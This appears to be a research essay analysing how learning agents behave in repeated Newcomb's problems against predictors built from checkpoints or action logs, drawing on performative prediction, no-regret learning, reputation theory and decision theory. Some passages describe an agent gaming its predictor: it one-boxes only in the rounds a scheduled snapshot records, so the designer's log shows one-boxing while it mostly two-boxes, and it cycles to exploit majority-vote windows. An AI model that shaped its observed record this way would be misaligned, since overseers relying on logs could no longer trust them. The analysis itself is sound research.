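The game has two actions per player and nondegenerate payoffs, so by Miyasawa's theorem fictitious play converges to the only Nash equilibrium, in which the agent takes both boxes and the opaque one is empty. But the agent would do better if it one-boxed and the box were full, and the predictor would do equally well, since it would still be right. In a zero-sum game, players never miss such an improvement by playing the equilibrium, because any outcome that is better for one player is worse for the other.

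In self-play, a learner trains to beat stored copies of itself. A real opponent might also exploit the weaknesses it finds in an old copy, so removing them makes the learner stronger. Relatedly, Bell and colleagues note that in a zero-sum game against an opponent who sees the agent's policy and responds to it as well as possible, a policy can be ratifiable only if it is a maximin strategy, one that secures the best worst-case result. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, does not aim to lower the agent's reward. It fills the box if the old copy one-boxes. If the agent learns to exploit that copy by two-boxing, the predictor will soon be using a copy that two-boxes, and will leave the box empty.

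The analogy does hold for Death in Damascus, where the predictor is an adversary. The game is matching pennies, with Death as the player who wants to match. A traveller who responds to the whole log goes to whichever city appears in it less often, so each city's share approaches one half, which is the optimal policy. The use of old copies therefore doesn't explain why one-boxing disappears in Newcomb's problem. A learner that best-responds to old copies does well or badly depending on whether the game's equilibrium is also the best policy, and in Newcomb's problem the equilibrium is the worst policy.

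Changing how the predictor samples old copies doesn't help, because it changes only how often the box is full. Some methods that work well in games would speed up the decline. Suppose the archive holds copies with p = 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. If the predictor favours the copies against which the agent scores worst, as a league might, it will mostly use the copy with p = 0.2, which leaves the box empty most often.

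Permanently keeping early copies in the archive protects against forgetting in a game, but in Newcomb's problem it rewards the agent for behaviour it has given up. If a fraction w of the predictor's samples always comes from an early copy that one-boxed every time, an agent that always takes both boxes earns Mw + K per round, while one that always takes one earns M. With the small payoffs, two-boxing is the better policy even in the long run once w exceeds one half. With the classic payoffs, w would have to exceed 0.999.

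### Stable and optimal points

The same conflict also arises in research on retraining. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictive models that influence the outcomes they predict. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains the model, it uses data that the earlier model helped to produce. A learner facing a checkpoint predictor is in a similar position, because an earlier policy determined how often the boxes were full.

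The theory evaluates a model by its loss, which is lower for better performance. "Stable" and "optimal" mean the same for models as for policies in performative reinforcement learning. A stable model has the lowest average loss of any model on the data that it produces, so retraining on those data would return it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest average loss when each model is judged on the data that it would produce.

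Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias shifts toward the forecast. In a simplified version, a forecaster announces that the chance of heads is 0.5 + x, the true chance becomes 0.7 + 0.1x, and the forecaster's loss is the squared error. The stable forecast has x = 0.222 and matches the true chance it produces. The optimal forecast has x = 0.25, which is slightly more extreme, because this makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Their average losses are almost the same, at 0.2006 for the stable forecast and 0.2000 for the optimal one.

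For Newcomb's problem, let the loss be the negative of the reward. If a policy with one-boxing probability q produced the predictions, a policy with probability p has an average loss, under the small payoffs, of

−(10q + 5(1 − p)).

For any fixed q, the loss is lowest at p = 0, the only stable point. When the predictions come from the policy itself, q equals p and the loss becomes −(5 + 5p). This is lowest at p = 1, the optimal point, and highest at p = 0.

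The same reversal occurs in other problems. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a problem's only stable point can have the highest loss of any model when each is scored on the data it produces, and that the gap between its loss and the optimum's can be arbitrarily large. The proof covers strongly convex losses, which otherwise tend to make performative problems easier.

### Why the closeness theorem does not apply

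Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal points lie close together under certain conditions. Let B be the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data, and let s be the most the data can change per unit of change in the model. Let c measure how strongly the loss curves upward as the model's parameters move away from the best ones. If c is greater than zero, the loss is strongly convex, and the distance between any stable point and any optimal point is at most 2Bs/c.

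In Newcomb's problem with the small payoffs, an empty box counts as 0 and a full one as 1. The loss changes by 10 when the box goes from empty to full, so B = 10. The probability of a full box changes by as much as p does, so s = 1. But the loss is linear in p, so c = 0 and the bound is infinite.

Curvature in the loss limits the effect of a small incentive. A slight tilt moves the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss only slightly, but any tilt moves the lowest point of a flat loss all the way to one edge. That is why K = $1,000 is enough to put the stable point at p = 0 when M = $1,000,000, and K = $1 would also be enough.

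A designer could add curvature by penalising policies that move away from a reference policy. If the reference policy is always one-boxing and the penalty is 25(1 − p)², then c = 50, the stable point rises to p = 0.9, and the optimal point stays at p = 1. They are 0.1 apart, well within the theorem's bound of 20/50 = 0.4. If the reference policy is always two-boxing and the penalty is 25p², the stable point is p = 0 and the optimal point of the penalised problem is p = 0.1. These points are also 0.1 apart, but both are near two-boxing. The penalty holds the policy near the reference, so it preserves one-boxing only if the reference policy already one-boxes.

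Perdomo and colleagues suggest a penalty of this kind for losses that lack curvature, and bound how far the loss at the resulting stable point can be from the best achievable loss. For the small payoffs, the bound in their proof is always above 2M = 20, whatever the penalty's strength. The best and worst policies differ by only 5, so the bound has no practical use here.

Strong convexity also helps make retraining converge. In repeated risk minimisation, the learner finds the best model for the current data, deploys it, collects new data and starts again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data do not respond too strongly to the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any of these conditions fails.

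In Newcomb's problem, retraining converges in one step despite the missing curvature, because the best response to any data is p = 0. Once the learner has deployed p = 0, further retraining changes nothing. Without curvature, however, this stable point can be far from the optimal one.

Death in Damascus has the opposite difficulty, because its only stable point is optimal but a traveller who always responds to the latest copy never reaches it. To show that retraining can fail without strong convexity, Perdomo and colleagues use an example that is Death in Damascus in different notation. The model parameter lies between −1 and 1, and the loss is proportional to the product of the old parameter and the new one. The best response is always the end of the range with the opposite sign, so retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever. If the parameter is 2p − 1, where p is now the probability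 of staying in Damascus, the traveller's chance of dying is one half plus half the product of the old and new parameters. The stable point is 0, where the traveller is equally likely to stay or leave.

### Retraining on the whole history

Averaging over the past can stop this alternation, just as fictitious play does in matching pennies. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an example in which a forecaster names a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the number is above one half and 1 otherwise, so a forecaster who trains only on the latest outcome jumps between 0 and 1. A forecaster who trains on all past outcomes settles close to one half, which is the optimal forecast. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) also finds that retraining with data from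 earlier rounds reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems than using only the latest data, and can do so faster.

Farina and Perdomo's main theorem is much more general, because it assumes nothing about how the data respond to the model. A learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model on the same data, and a no-regret learner is one whose regret per round goes to zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that if such a learner picks at random from all the models it has deployed, the resulting mixture is stable up to an error equal to its regret per round. A further theorem lets the data in each round depend on every model deployed so far, which covers all the stored predictors described earlier and any lag, bounded or not.

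In Newcomb's problem, this theorem gives a simple limit on one-boxing. Like the gap that Mandal measured, the learner's regret is K times the sum of its values of p. Dividing by K and by the number of rounds T gives

average p = regret / (KT).

This goes to zero for any no-regret learner, not only Hedge. Farina and Perdomo quote a standard bound for gradient descent with shrinking steps. Applied directly to p, it limits regret here to 1.5K√T, so the average p is at most 1.5/√T, which is 15 per cent after 100 rounds and 1.5 per cent after 10,000. Neither M nor the lag appears in this bound.

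The result is also a reason to doubt that regret is a sensible target for this task. With the small payoffs, an agent that always one-boxes earns 10 per round and has a regret of 5, while an agent that always two-boxes earns 5 per round once the predictor has caught up and has no regret. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) notes that regret has no clear interpretation when the environment can adapt to the player. Regret assumes that a different policy would have met the same boxes, which is false if the predictor has had time to respond.

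Farina and Perdomo see stability as desirable because it prevents runaway feedback, in which each retraining changes the data and so makes more retraining necessary. In Newcomb's problem, the policy does stop changing once it reaches p = 0, but there it earns the lowest reward that any fixed policy can earn. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stable solutions can maximise the loss, and they leave open which conditions would make stable points optimal as well.

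### Faster and slower redeployment

The basic theory assumes that the data depend only on the latest model. Brown and colleagues let the data depend on the previous state too, and two of their examples closely match predictors that use stored behaviour. In one, the population is split into k equal groups, and each group reacts to a different one of the last k models. This resembles a predictor that samples equally from the last k checkpoints. In the other, the data are a weighted average of the previous data and the response to the new model, as with the moving-average predictor.

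Brown and colleagues compare models by their loss once the data have stopped changing, so the lag does not affect which policy is optimal. They also prove that stable and optimal models are close together, but their bound on the distance again divides by the curvature of the loss, so it is infinite for a linear payoff.

One paper compares a learner that retrains every round with one that waits k rounds, until all the groups have caught up. Under the paper's conditions, both reach the same stable point. In a simulation of credit scoring with three groups of 18,357 loan applicants, the learner that waited needed fewer retrainings to converge when the applicants' response was weak or moderate, but the learner that retrained every round always needed fewer rounds in total.

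In Newcomb's problem, the same comparison shows that waiting only postpones the decline. Suppose the predictor samples equally from the last three policies, all of which one-boxed. A learner that retrains at once switches to two-boxing and earns 15, then 11.7, then 8.3, and 5 from then on. A learner that waits three rounds earns 10 in each and then goes through the same sequence. It still learns to two-box, because when it retrains, it chooses the best response to boxes that are already filled.

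*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) finds that timing matters more. It treats the interaction between a decision-maker and the people who adapt to its model as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. The decision-maker can take either role by adjusting how often it updates its model. In zero-sum games, following is never worse than leading. The paper also gives examples from common learning problems where both sides prefer the decision-maker to follow.

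Newcomb's problem favours leading. An agent that leads chooses p knowing that the predictor will respond to it, so it picks p = 1 and earns 10. An agent that follows takes the boxes as given, so it picks p = 0 and earns 5 in the long run. Perdomo and colleagues similarly show that the Stackelberg solution for a decision-maker who leads is the performatively optimal model.

Slow updates make the agent a leader only if it also compares the results of different policies. Suppose a learner has held p at 0.6 long enough for the predictor to catch up, and earns an average of 8 per round. It then tries p = 0.7. While the predictor still uses old copies, the average falls to 6 + 5 × 0.3 = 7.5, so one-boxing more often looks like a mistake. Once the predictor has caught up, the average rises to 7 + 5 × 0.3 = 8.5, which is higher than the original 8.

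The length of the trial therefore decides which way the learner moves. If the predictor is L rounds behind and the learner averages its reward over W rounds after each switch, an increase in p looks worthwhile only if

W > L × M / (M − K).

The trial must last more than twice as long as the lag for the small payoffs, but only about 0.1 per cent longer than the lag for the classic ones, because there a small rise in the chance of a full box is worth far more than the lost $1,000. Shorter trials push the learner toward two-boxing, even though it compares whole policies.

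Random variation makes the required trials even longer. With the small payoffs and independent draws, the reward per round for a policy near p = 0.6 has a standard deviation of about 5.5. To make the difference between 8 and 8.5 twice as large as its standard error, the learner would need about 900 rounds at each value of p, not counting the rounds in which the predictor is catching up. A learner could need fewer rounds if it compared policies with values of p further apart, or if it worked out how its present choices affect later predictions instead of measuring each policy's long-run reward from scratch.

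## Learners that count future rounds

An agent that learns from one round at a time gets no credit when the predictor fills a later box because of its earlier choices. Training can give it that credit by scoring each choice on the return, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with a reward k rounds ahead multiplied by γ^k. At γ = 0.9, a full box worth 10 counts as 9 if it comes one round later and about 3.5 if it comes ten rounds later.

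Two-boxing adds K to the return immediately. One-boxing adds nothing immediately but makes some later boxes more likely to be full. Suppose the predictor fills each box with a probability equal to a weighted average of past actions, in which an action from k rounds ago has weight w_k. One-boxing then pays when

M(w₁γ + w₂γ² + w₃γ³ + …) > K.

This inequality omits the contents of the current box and the agent's later choices because they add the same amount to the return whichever action the agent takes now. So if the weights are the same in every round and the run has no fixed end, an agent that maximises its return either always one-boxes or never does. The thresholds for particular predictors are calculated from this inequality, and the simplest one matches a published result.

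### Copying the action from L rounds ago

If the predictor copies the action from L rounds ago, that action has all the weight, and one-boxing pays when

γ^L > K/M.

With the small payoffs and γ = 0.9, an agent that one-boxes gives up 5 now for 10 later. The later 10 is worth 5.31 now if the lag is six rounds but only 4.78 if it is seven, so the agent does better to one-box at six rounds and two-box at seven. The table gives the longest lag at which one-boxing is still better.

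| Discount factor | Small payoffs | Classic payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 rounds | 65 rounds |
| 0.99 | 68 rounds | 687 rounds |
| 0.999 | 692 rounds | 6,904 rounds |

The longest allowable lag depends more on the learner's discount factor γ than on the size of the prize M. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes that lag about ten times as long, while multiplying M by 100 at γ = 0.9 adds only about 44 rounds.

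In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach the same condition for a lag of one round. They analyse the donation game, in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. Against tit for tat, a learner moves to always cooperating if γ exceeds c/b and to always defecting otherwise. A predictor that copies the last action plays tit for tat, with K as the cost and M as the benefit.

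They also study players who observe a partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise assume it is good. If reputation depends only on the partner's last action, cooperation is stable when γq exceeds c/b. The corresponding predictor checks the last recorded action in a fraction q of rounds and in the rest fills the box without checking. At γ = 0.9, it would have to check about 56 per cent of rounds under the small payoffs, but only about one round in 900 under the classic ones.

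A more forgiving rule can remove the incentive. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a player cooperates if the two players' last moves matched and defects if they differed. Geng and colleagues find that learners can sustain cooperation this way only if γ exceeds c/(b − c). A predictor with this strategy would fill the box whenever its last prediction was right, even if it had correctly left the box empty. Under the small payoffs, c/(b − c) is 1, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough. An agent that always takes both boxes earns 15, 5, 15, 5 and so on, which averages 10, the same as one-boxing, but the larger rewards come first.

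### What the learner has to remember

A high discount factor isn't enough on its own, because the learner also has to connect a full box with a choice it made L rounds earlier. REINFORCE can do this if it scores each action on the whole return that follows. With a policy that stays fixed during a long episode, the expected update per round is then

p(1 − p)(γ^L M − K).

At γ = 1, this equals the true slope for live prediction, (M − K) · p(1 − p), so the longer return includes the term that one-round episodes leave out. Near the threshold, however, the signal is weak. With the small payoffs, a lag of six rounds and γ = 0.9, one-boxing is ahead by only 0.31, while each box varies at random between 0 and 10. A learner might need very many rounds to detect a difference of that size.

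Q-learning can fail even with a very patient learner. It moves its estimate for an action toward the reward just received plus the discount factor γ times the estimated value of the next situation. If the agent has no record of its own past actions, every round looks the same to it, so the estimated value of the next situation is the same for both actions. At any fixed policy, the estimates for the two actions still differ by K, and the learner favours two-boxing whatever the value of γ.

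Such a learner may stay close to one-boxing if it explores very little, as the ε-greedy learner did under live prediction. Geng and colleagues find a similar state in the one-shot donation game when the exploration rate is below 1 − √(c/b), but they attribute it to insufficient exploration, and it disappears above that rate.

Giving the Q-learner a memory of its last L actions solves this problem, since the situation after one-boxing then differs from the situation after two-boxing. But a learner that keeps a separate estimate for every possible history must track 64 histories for a lag of six rounds, and about 4 × 10^19 for a lag of 65. A neural network could share what it learns between histories, but with a table, the number of histories would limit the learner long before discounting did under the classic payoffs.

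Longer returns also encourage one-boxing much less when the predictor uses a checkpoint than when it uses a log of actions, because only a training update can change what a later checkpoint does. Suppose an episode of 50 rounds takes place between two updates. Whether each box is filled depends on parameters from before the episode, so one-boxing cannot fill a later box within the same return, and two-boxing earns K more in each round at any γ. One-boxing could earn more only if the return continued across updates and the learner took into account how its present behaviour changes the checkpoint that the predictor will load later.

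### Known endings and scheduled snapshots

If the agent knows when the run ends, it can two-box in the final L rounds without losing anything, because those actions only affect boxes that would arrive after the run is over. In a run of 100 rounds with the small payoffs, a lag L of six, no discounting and full boxes at the start, the best plan is to one-box for 94 rounds and then two-box for six. This earns 1,030, compared with 1,000 for one-boxing in every round. If the run is no longer than the lag, the agent should two-box throughout.

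If the designer stops the run at random, the agent never knows that a round is too late for its choice to affect a later prediction. For an agent that does not otherwise discount future rewards, a 1 per cent chance of stopping after each round has the same effect as γ = 0.99, so under the small payoffs one-boxing is the better choice with a lag of up to 68 rounds.

If the designer never refreshes the copy, the lag is effectively infinite, so two-boxing is better even for an agent that values all rounds equally.

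A planning agent can exploit a predictor that refreshes on a known schedule. Suppose the predictor records one action every ten rounds and uses it to fill the next ten boxes. At γ = 0.9 with the small payoffs, one-boxing in the recorded round gives up 5 and brings later rewards with a discounted value of about 59. One-boxing in any other round gives up 5 and brings no later reward. The agent therefore one-boxes only when the predictor is recording, and it averages 14.5 a round. The designer would see only one-boxing in the log, even though the agent took both boxes in 90 per cent of rounds. This plan fails if the agent can't tell which round the predictor will record.

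### Averages over past actions

Under the moving-average predictor, which gives the newest action a weight of β, one-boxing adds Mβγ/(1 − γ(1 − β)) to the return. This exceeds K when

β > K(1 − γ) / (γ(M − K)).

At γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.11 under the small payoffs and about 0.00011 under the classic ones. The earlier example with β = 0.1 falls just short of the small-payoff threshold, since one-boxing there gives up 5 for later rewards worth 4.74.

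The information can be older when the predictor averages past actions than when it copies a single one, because an average always puts some weight on the latest action, whose effect arrives in the next round with little discounting. At the small-payoff threshold, the average age of the information is nine rounds, compared with a limit of six for the copying predictor. Under the classic payoffs, M is a thousand times K, so a tiny weight is enough and the average age can reach almost 9,000 rounds, compared with 65.

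The same applies to a plain average of the last n actions. With the small payoffs and γ = 0.9, one-boxing gives a higher discounted return than two-boxing for windows of up to 13 actions.

A predictor that averages the agent's entire log is different, because each new action has less weight than the one before. In round t, the log holds t − 1 actions, so each has weight 1/(t − 1). In a run of T rounds without discounting, one-boxing in round s adds

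M(1/s + 1/(s + 1) + … + 1/(T − 1)),

which is close to M ln(T/s) when s is large. The best plan is to one-box while this exceeds K, which is until about round T · e^(−K/M), and to two-box from then on.

With the small payoffs, the agent switches to two-boxing 61 per cent of the way through. In a run of 1,000 rounds, it one-boxes until about round 606 and earns 10 a round. Its first reward after the switch is 15. The expected reward then falls as two-boxing actions accumulate in the log, but the run ends before it drops below the 10 a round from one-boxing. In the last round it is still about 11.07, which is also the average over the whole run, K + M · e^(−K/M).

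Under the classic payoffs, this plan earns only about 50 cents a round more than one-boxing throughout, and the agent still one-boxes for 99.9 per cent of the run.

Discounting makes a full-log predictor much worse at sustaining one-boxing in an endless run. Each new action has less weight as the log grows, so at any γ below 1, two-boxing eventually gives the higher discounted return. For an agent with γ = 0.9 and a log that starts empty, this happens after round 11 under the small payoffs and after about round 9,000 under the classic ones. Keeping more history makes the predictor's average more precise, but it also reduces the effect of the agent's current behaviour on the predictions.

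### Majority votes

The inequality does not apply to a majority vote over the last n actions, because an extra one-boxing action gains the agent nothing unless it changes the majority. If n is 101, a planning agent can repeat a block of 101 rounds, one-boxing in 51 and two-boxing in 50. Every window then contains exactly 51 one-boxing actions, so the box is always full. The average reward is about 12.48 with the small payoffs, and it approaches 12.5 as the window grows.

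Unlike an agent that chooses at random, this one needs no safety margin, because it controls the exact count.

The majority rule also makes the starting point important. At γ = 0.9, two agents facing the same predictor can settle into opposite habits. An agent with a bare majority of one-boxing actions has good reason to keep it, because losing it empties the next box. But an agent whose last 101 actions were all two-boxing would have to one-box 51 times before it found a full box. Discounted to the start, it would lose about 50 in rewards and gain less than 0.5, so it keeps two-boxing. At γ = 0.99, it would lose about 200 and gain at least 299, so switching is worthwhile.

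In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) answer a general version of the question of whether a cleverer predictor could stop an agent from earning 12.5. They study a repeated game between an optimiser and a no-regret learner. Here, the agent is the optimiser and the predictor is the learner, which again scores 1 for each correct prediction.

The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is what the optimiser earns by committing to a strategy before the other player responds. If the agent commits to one-boxing with probability just over one half, the most accurate prediction is always one-boxing. The agent then finds a full box every time and earns almost 12.5. Against a predictor that follows the proportional rule, the same agent would earn only about 7.5.

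Deng and colleagues prove that the optimiser can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. Suppose the agent one-boxes 55 per cent of the time. Each empty box then lowers the predictor's expected number of correct predictions by 0.1. If the predictor's regret over 1,000,000 rounds is at most 1,000, it can leave at most 10,000 boxes empty, or 1 per cent. The agent therefore averages at least 12.15 per round, and in a longer run it can raise that average by one-boxing closer to half the time.

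They also prove that the optimiser cannot do better in the long run if the learner has only two actions, as this predictor does. In the rounds with a full box, the agent must one-box at least about half the time, since otherwise the predictor would have done better by leaving those boxes empty. That limits the agent to an average of 12.5 in those rounds, and it can earn at most 5 when the box is empty.

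This ceiling depends on the number of actions. Deng and colleagues give an example with three actions, in which the optimiser plays one action for the first half of the game and another for the second half. The learner's best response in the second half is an action it avoids because that action did so badly in the first half. The optimiser averages 1 per round, although the Stackelberg value is 0. The example applies to mean-based learners such as Hedge, which rarely choose an action whose total past reward is far behind the best. A predictor that chose among three prize sizes might be open to the same kind of exploitation, with the agent spending half the run shaping the record and the other half profiting from it.

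The remaining protection is a stronger property called no-swap-regret. A learner has it if, over the rounds in which it made any given choice, no other single choice would have done noticeably better. Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can never get more than the Stackelberg value from such a learner, however many actions the learner has.

An optimiser can lose its guarantee when it faces more than one predictor. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which an optimiser facing two no-regret learners earns less than the Stackelberg value. The paper proves a guarantee for a different benchmark, in which the learners respond with a correlated equilibrium (a pattern of play that may coordinate their actions). The problem should not arise when several predictors are each scored only on their own accuracy, because then no predictor's best choice depends on what the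 others do.

In these results, the proportional rule gives the agent more reason to one-box, but a predictor trained to be right as often as possible would learn the majority rule. Against an agent that one-boxes 60 per cent of the time, the majority rule is right in 60 per cent of rounds and the proportional rule in only 52 per cent.

### Reputation with limited records

Economists have studied a similar problem in the theory of reputation. A firm that sells to a different customer each day can profit today by providing poor quality, but tomorrow's customer may have heard about it. The firm corresponds to the agent and its customers to the predictor.

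*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) gives the classic result. Suppose there is some chance, however small, that the long-run player is a type that always plays the pure strategy he would most like to commit to. Then his payoff in any Nash equilibrium exceeds a bound that approaches the payoff from that commitment as his discount factor approaches one. This is because his opponents eventually come to expect the strategy if he always plays it, and respond accordingly, as the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Reputation Effects* explain. In Newcomb's problem, that strategy is one-boxing, which pays 10. The higher payoff of 12.5 requires mixing the two actions.

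This result assumes that customers can see the full history. In Liu's *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (2011), customers must pay to look up a firm's past behaviour, so they look back only a limited number of periods. An opportunistic firm behaves well until its last exploitation is too old for any customer to find, then exploits its customers and starts again. The working-paper version calls this reputation renewal and finds it in every equilibrium for a wide class of reputation games.

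The planning agent does much the same against a majority vote. It can two-box 50 times and then one-box 51 times, so that its old two-boxing actions leave the window just as it starts adding new ones. The scheduled snapshot allows an even more profitable cycle, in which the agent one-boxes only once every ten rounds. Under the proportional rule with fixed weights, the agent gains nothing by building up a good record and then exploiting it. The benefit of one-boxing is the same whether the record is good or bad, so if one-boxing is the better choice in one round, it is the better choice in every round.

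Liu and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Limited records and reputation bubbles*, consider customers who see only the last few periods but know for certain that the firm is opportunistic. Trust still grows gradually. Well-informed customers join and add to a "reputation bubble", which harms less informed customers who come later. This part of the theory doesn't apply to a predictor that simply counts stored actions, because the bubble depends on customers reasoning about when the firm will exploit them. It might apply to a predictor that was itself a capable model and could reason about the agent's plans.

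### Agents stronger than their predictors

A predictor that reads a log can be far simpler than the agent it predicts. In the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy and Abram Demski debated whether a powerful agent would learn to one-box against such a predictor. They gave no proofs, but most of their disagreement depends on assumptions that the calculations above can separate.

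Kosoy argued that any reinforcement learning algorithm would converge to one-boxing in a repeated Newcomb's problem, because one-boxing gets the money and the agent would come to believe that taking one box causes the money to appear. This claim is too broad as stated. Bell and colleagues showed that value-based learners with one-round returns can't settle on one-boxing as long as they keep accurate estimates of the value of both actions, and a Q-learner without memory has the same problem even if it gives heavy weight to future rounds.

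Demski asked what would happen if the predictor learned from experience but was much slower than the agent. He worried that the agent might settle on two-boxing or never settle. While two-boxing, the agent would be drawn to a model in which one-boxing controlled the predictor, and once it was one-boxing, to a model in which its action had no such control.

Kosoy replied that the answer depends on what the predictor learns from. If it learns from the agent's past choices, the agent can model the predictor completely and will know that one-boxing for long enough causes it to fill the box. If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code, the agent will converge to two-boxing. The first case is close to predicting from a log of the agent's behaviour, and the second is close to predicting from a checkpoint.

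Demski then raised the case of steep discounting. If the agent meets the predictor only at long intervals, the immediate gain from two-boxing may outweigh the later gains from one-boxing. The agent would then take both boxes at each meeting, yet prefer to have been the sort of agent that predictably takes one. Kosoy answered that such an agent should two-box, because it prefers the short-term gain. She was interested in what happens as γ approaches 1, and pointed out that an agent that starts in ignorance needs to value the future to have time to learn.

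Each is right under a different assumption about the first few boxes. With the small payoffs and γ = 0.9, a lag of seven rounds is just long enough to make two-boxing better if earlier records have already determined the first seven boxes. Always one-boxing is then worth about 2.2 less than always two-boxing. If the predictor gets those seven rounds right, the one-boxing agent finds seven more full boxes, worth about 52.2, and comes out 50 ahead. Demski accepted that two-boxing makes sense for a steeply discounting agent if the predictor's initial guess is fixed or random. His case for one-boxing requires a predictor that can work out the agent's first choice by reasoning about the agent's code.

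Demski also compared steep discounting to hyperbolic discounting, under which people make plans and then abandon them. The agents considered here don't do this, because with a constant γ and a fixed lag, an agent that prefers to two-box now also plans to two-box in every later round. But it would accept a binding promise to one-box if the predictor could see the promise, because the loss of K and the gain of M would then fall in the same round.

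His other objection was that in the last round, an agent that expects no more Newcomb-like problems has no future reason to one-box, and even a weak predictor might anticipate this. The loss could then spread to earlier rounds. If the last box will be empty whatever the agent does, one-boxing in the round before has no later benefit, so that box will be empty too, and so on.

A predictor that copies old actions stops this chain, because it cannot anticipate the ending. In the 100-round example with a lag of six, one-boxing in round 94 still fills the box in round 100, so the agent two-boxes only in the last six rounds. It would one-box less with a more capable predictor that could foresee the ending.

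Kosoy doubted that a weak predictor could be right in the first round against a much stronger agent, because the agent could work out the prediction and do the opposite. Demski replied that it could, but would have no reason to. Both later described agents that benefit from making themselves easy to predict. Demski suggested that an agent could practise on smaller problems and learn to commit early in its deliberation, while the slower predictor could still follow it. In Kosoy's version, the predictor simulates the agent, and assumes it will two-box if it runs a program that takes too much compute to simulate. The agent can then learn that it gets the larger prize if it avoids such programs and one-boxes.

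## Whether an old checkpoint's choice is evidence about the present one

An agent that understands how its predictor works can reason about the prediction as well as learn from rewards. Suppose it knows that this round's prediction has already been drawn independently from a checkpoint L updates old, but it doesn't know what the checkpoint chose. Causal, evidential and functional decision theory differ on what this agent should choose. Their recommendations can depend on how closely the checkpoint resembles the agent and how much the agent knows about itself.

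### Causal decision theory

In a single round, causal decision theory recommends two-boxing, whatever the lag between the stored behaviour and the present choice. In a repeated task, it may recommend one-boxing to increase later rewards. If the predictor uses a log of past actions, whether the later gain outweighs the immediate loss depends on the payoffs, the lag and the discount factor.

With a checkpoint predictor, the agent also has to work out how its choice will affect the next update. For example, with the small payoffs, p = 0.6, a box that is full with probability 0.6, and REINFORCE with a learning rate of 0.01, one-boxing raises θ by 0.024 on average and two-boxing lowers it by 0.066. This difference of 0.09 leaves p about 0.022 higher after one-boxing than after two-boxing. If that difference lasts, it adds about 0.11 to the average reward in each later round where both the agent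 and the predictor use the new parameters. One-boxing then makes up for the lost 5 after about 46 such rounds.

Subtracting the average reward as a baseline changes this calculation but not the expected update. The average reward is 8 and one-boxing earns only 6, so one-boxing now lowers θ too, by 0.008, while two-boxing lowers it by 0.018. The gap is a ninth of its earlier size. When p and the probability that the box is full are both 0.2, the gap reverses. One-boxing earns 2 when the average is 6, so it lowers θ by 0.032, while two-boxing lowers it by only 0.002. One-boxing then makes later one-boxing less likely than two-boxing does, so a causal reasoner has no reason to one-box, however much it values the future.

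The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* also describes the view that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, although one-boxing itself remains irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, note that by causal decision theory's own standard, an agent should stop using the theory for future Newcomb-like problems but keep using it for those already under way. With one round per update and a lag of 100, the agent would two-box for the next 100 rounds, whose boxes depend on checkpoints it can no longer change, and then one-box. This plan works only if the predictor tells each checkpoint which round it is predicting. If the predictor shows the checkpoint the old round number instead, the checkpoint two-boxes and the later boxes are empty.

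A causal reasoner might also one-box because it could be the copy that the predictor is sampling. Let h be the agent's probability that it is. If it is the sampled copy, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill a later agent's box, so one-boxing is better overall when

hM > (1 − h)K.

This requires h to exceed 1/3 under the small payoffs and about 0.001 under the classic ones. If the predictor samples once for every real round, h is about one half. However, the argument assumes that a sampled copy cares about the later agent's reward. If the agent cares only about its own reward, and sampled copies receive none, its choice affects that reward only in real rounds, so two-boxing is better. The argument does not apply to a predictor that uses a log, because every logged action comes from a real round.

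### Whether two checkpoints compute the same function

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory as an alternative to the other two theories. It treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. The agent picks the output that would have the best results, assuming that anything else computing the same function gives the same output. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators may differ in design, but if both work, both return 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, whether they run today or next week.

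One can argue that an old checkpoint computes the same function as the present one. Even with slightly different parameters, the two may work through the same considerations about the boxes and reach the same conclusion. If so, the lag between them doesn't matter, because a function gives the same output for the same input at any time, and the agent should one-box.

One can also argue that training replaces one function with another. A policy with p = 0.2 and a policy with p = 0.6 respond differently to the same two boxes. In the formal version of the theory, the function's inputs include the agent's model of the world as well as its observations, and training can change that model. If the checkpoint computed a different function, or the same one on different inputs, then under the theory its output doesn't depend on the present decision, and the agent should two-box.

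Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an imperfect model or a random agent weakens the dependence without eliminating it. A simple extension of their calculation uses s, the agent's probability that the checkpoint computes the same function on the same input. One-boxing is then better when sM > K, so s must exceed 0.5 under the small payoffs but only 0.001 under the classic ones. The same condition holds if the function outputs a probability of one-boxing instead of a definite choice.

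The theory does not supply a value for s. Its formula takes as given how each function's output affects everything else, and Yudkowsky and Soares call working out these dependences perhaps the theory's largest open problem. For neural networks the problem is practical as well as philosophical, because almost every update changes some of the parameters but many leave the answer to a particular question unchanged, and the theory doesn't specify which of these facts matters. With the classic payoffs, even a small chance that the functions are the same is enough to favour one-boxing.

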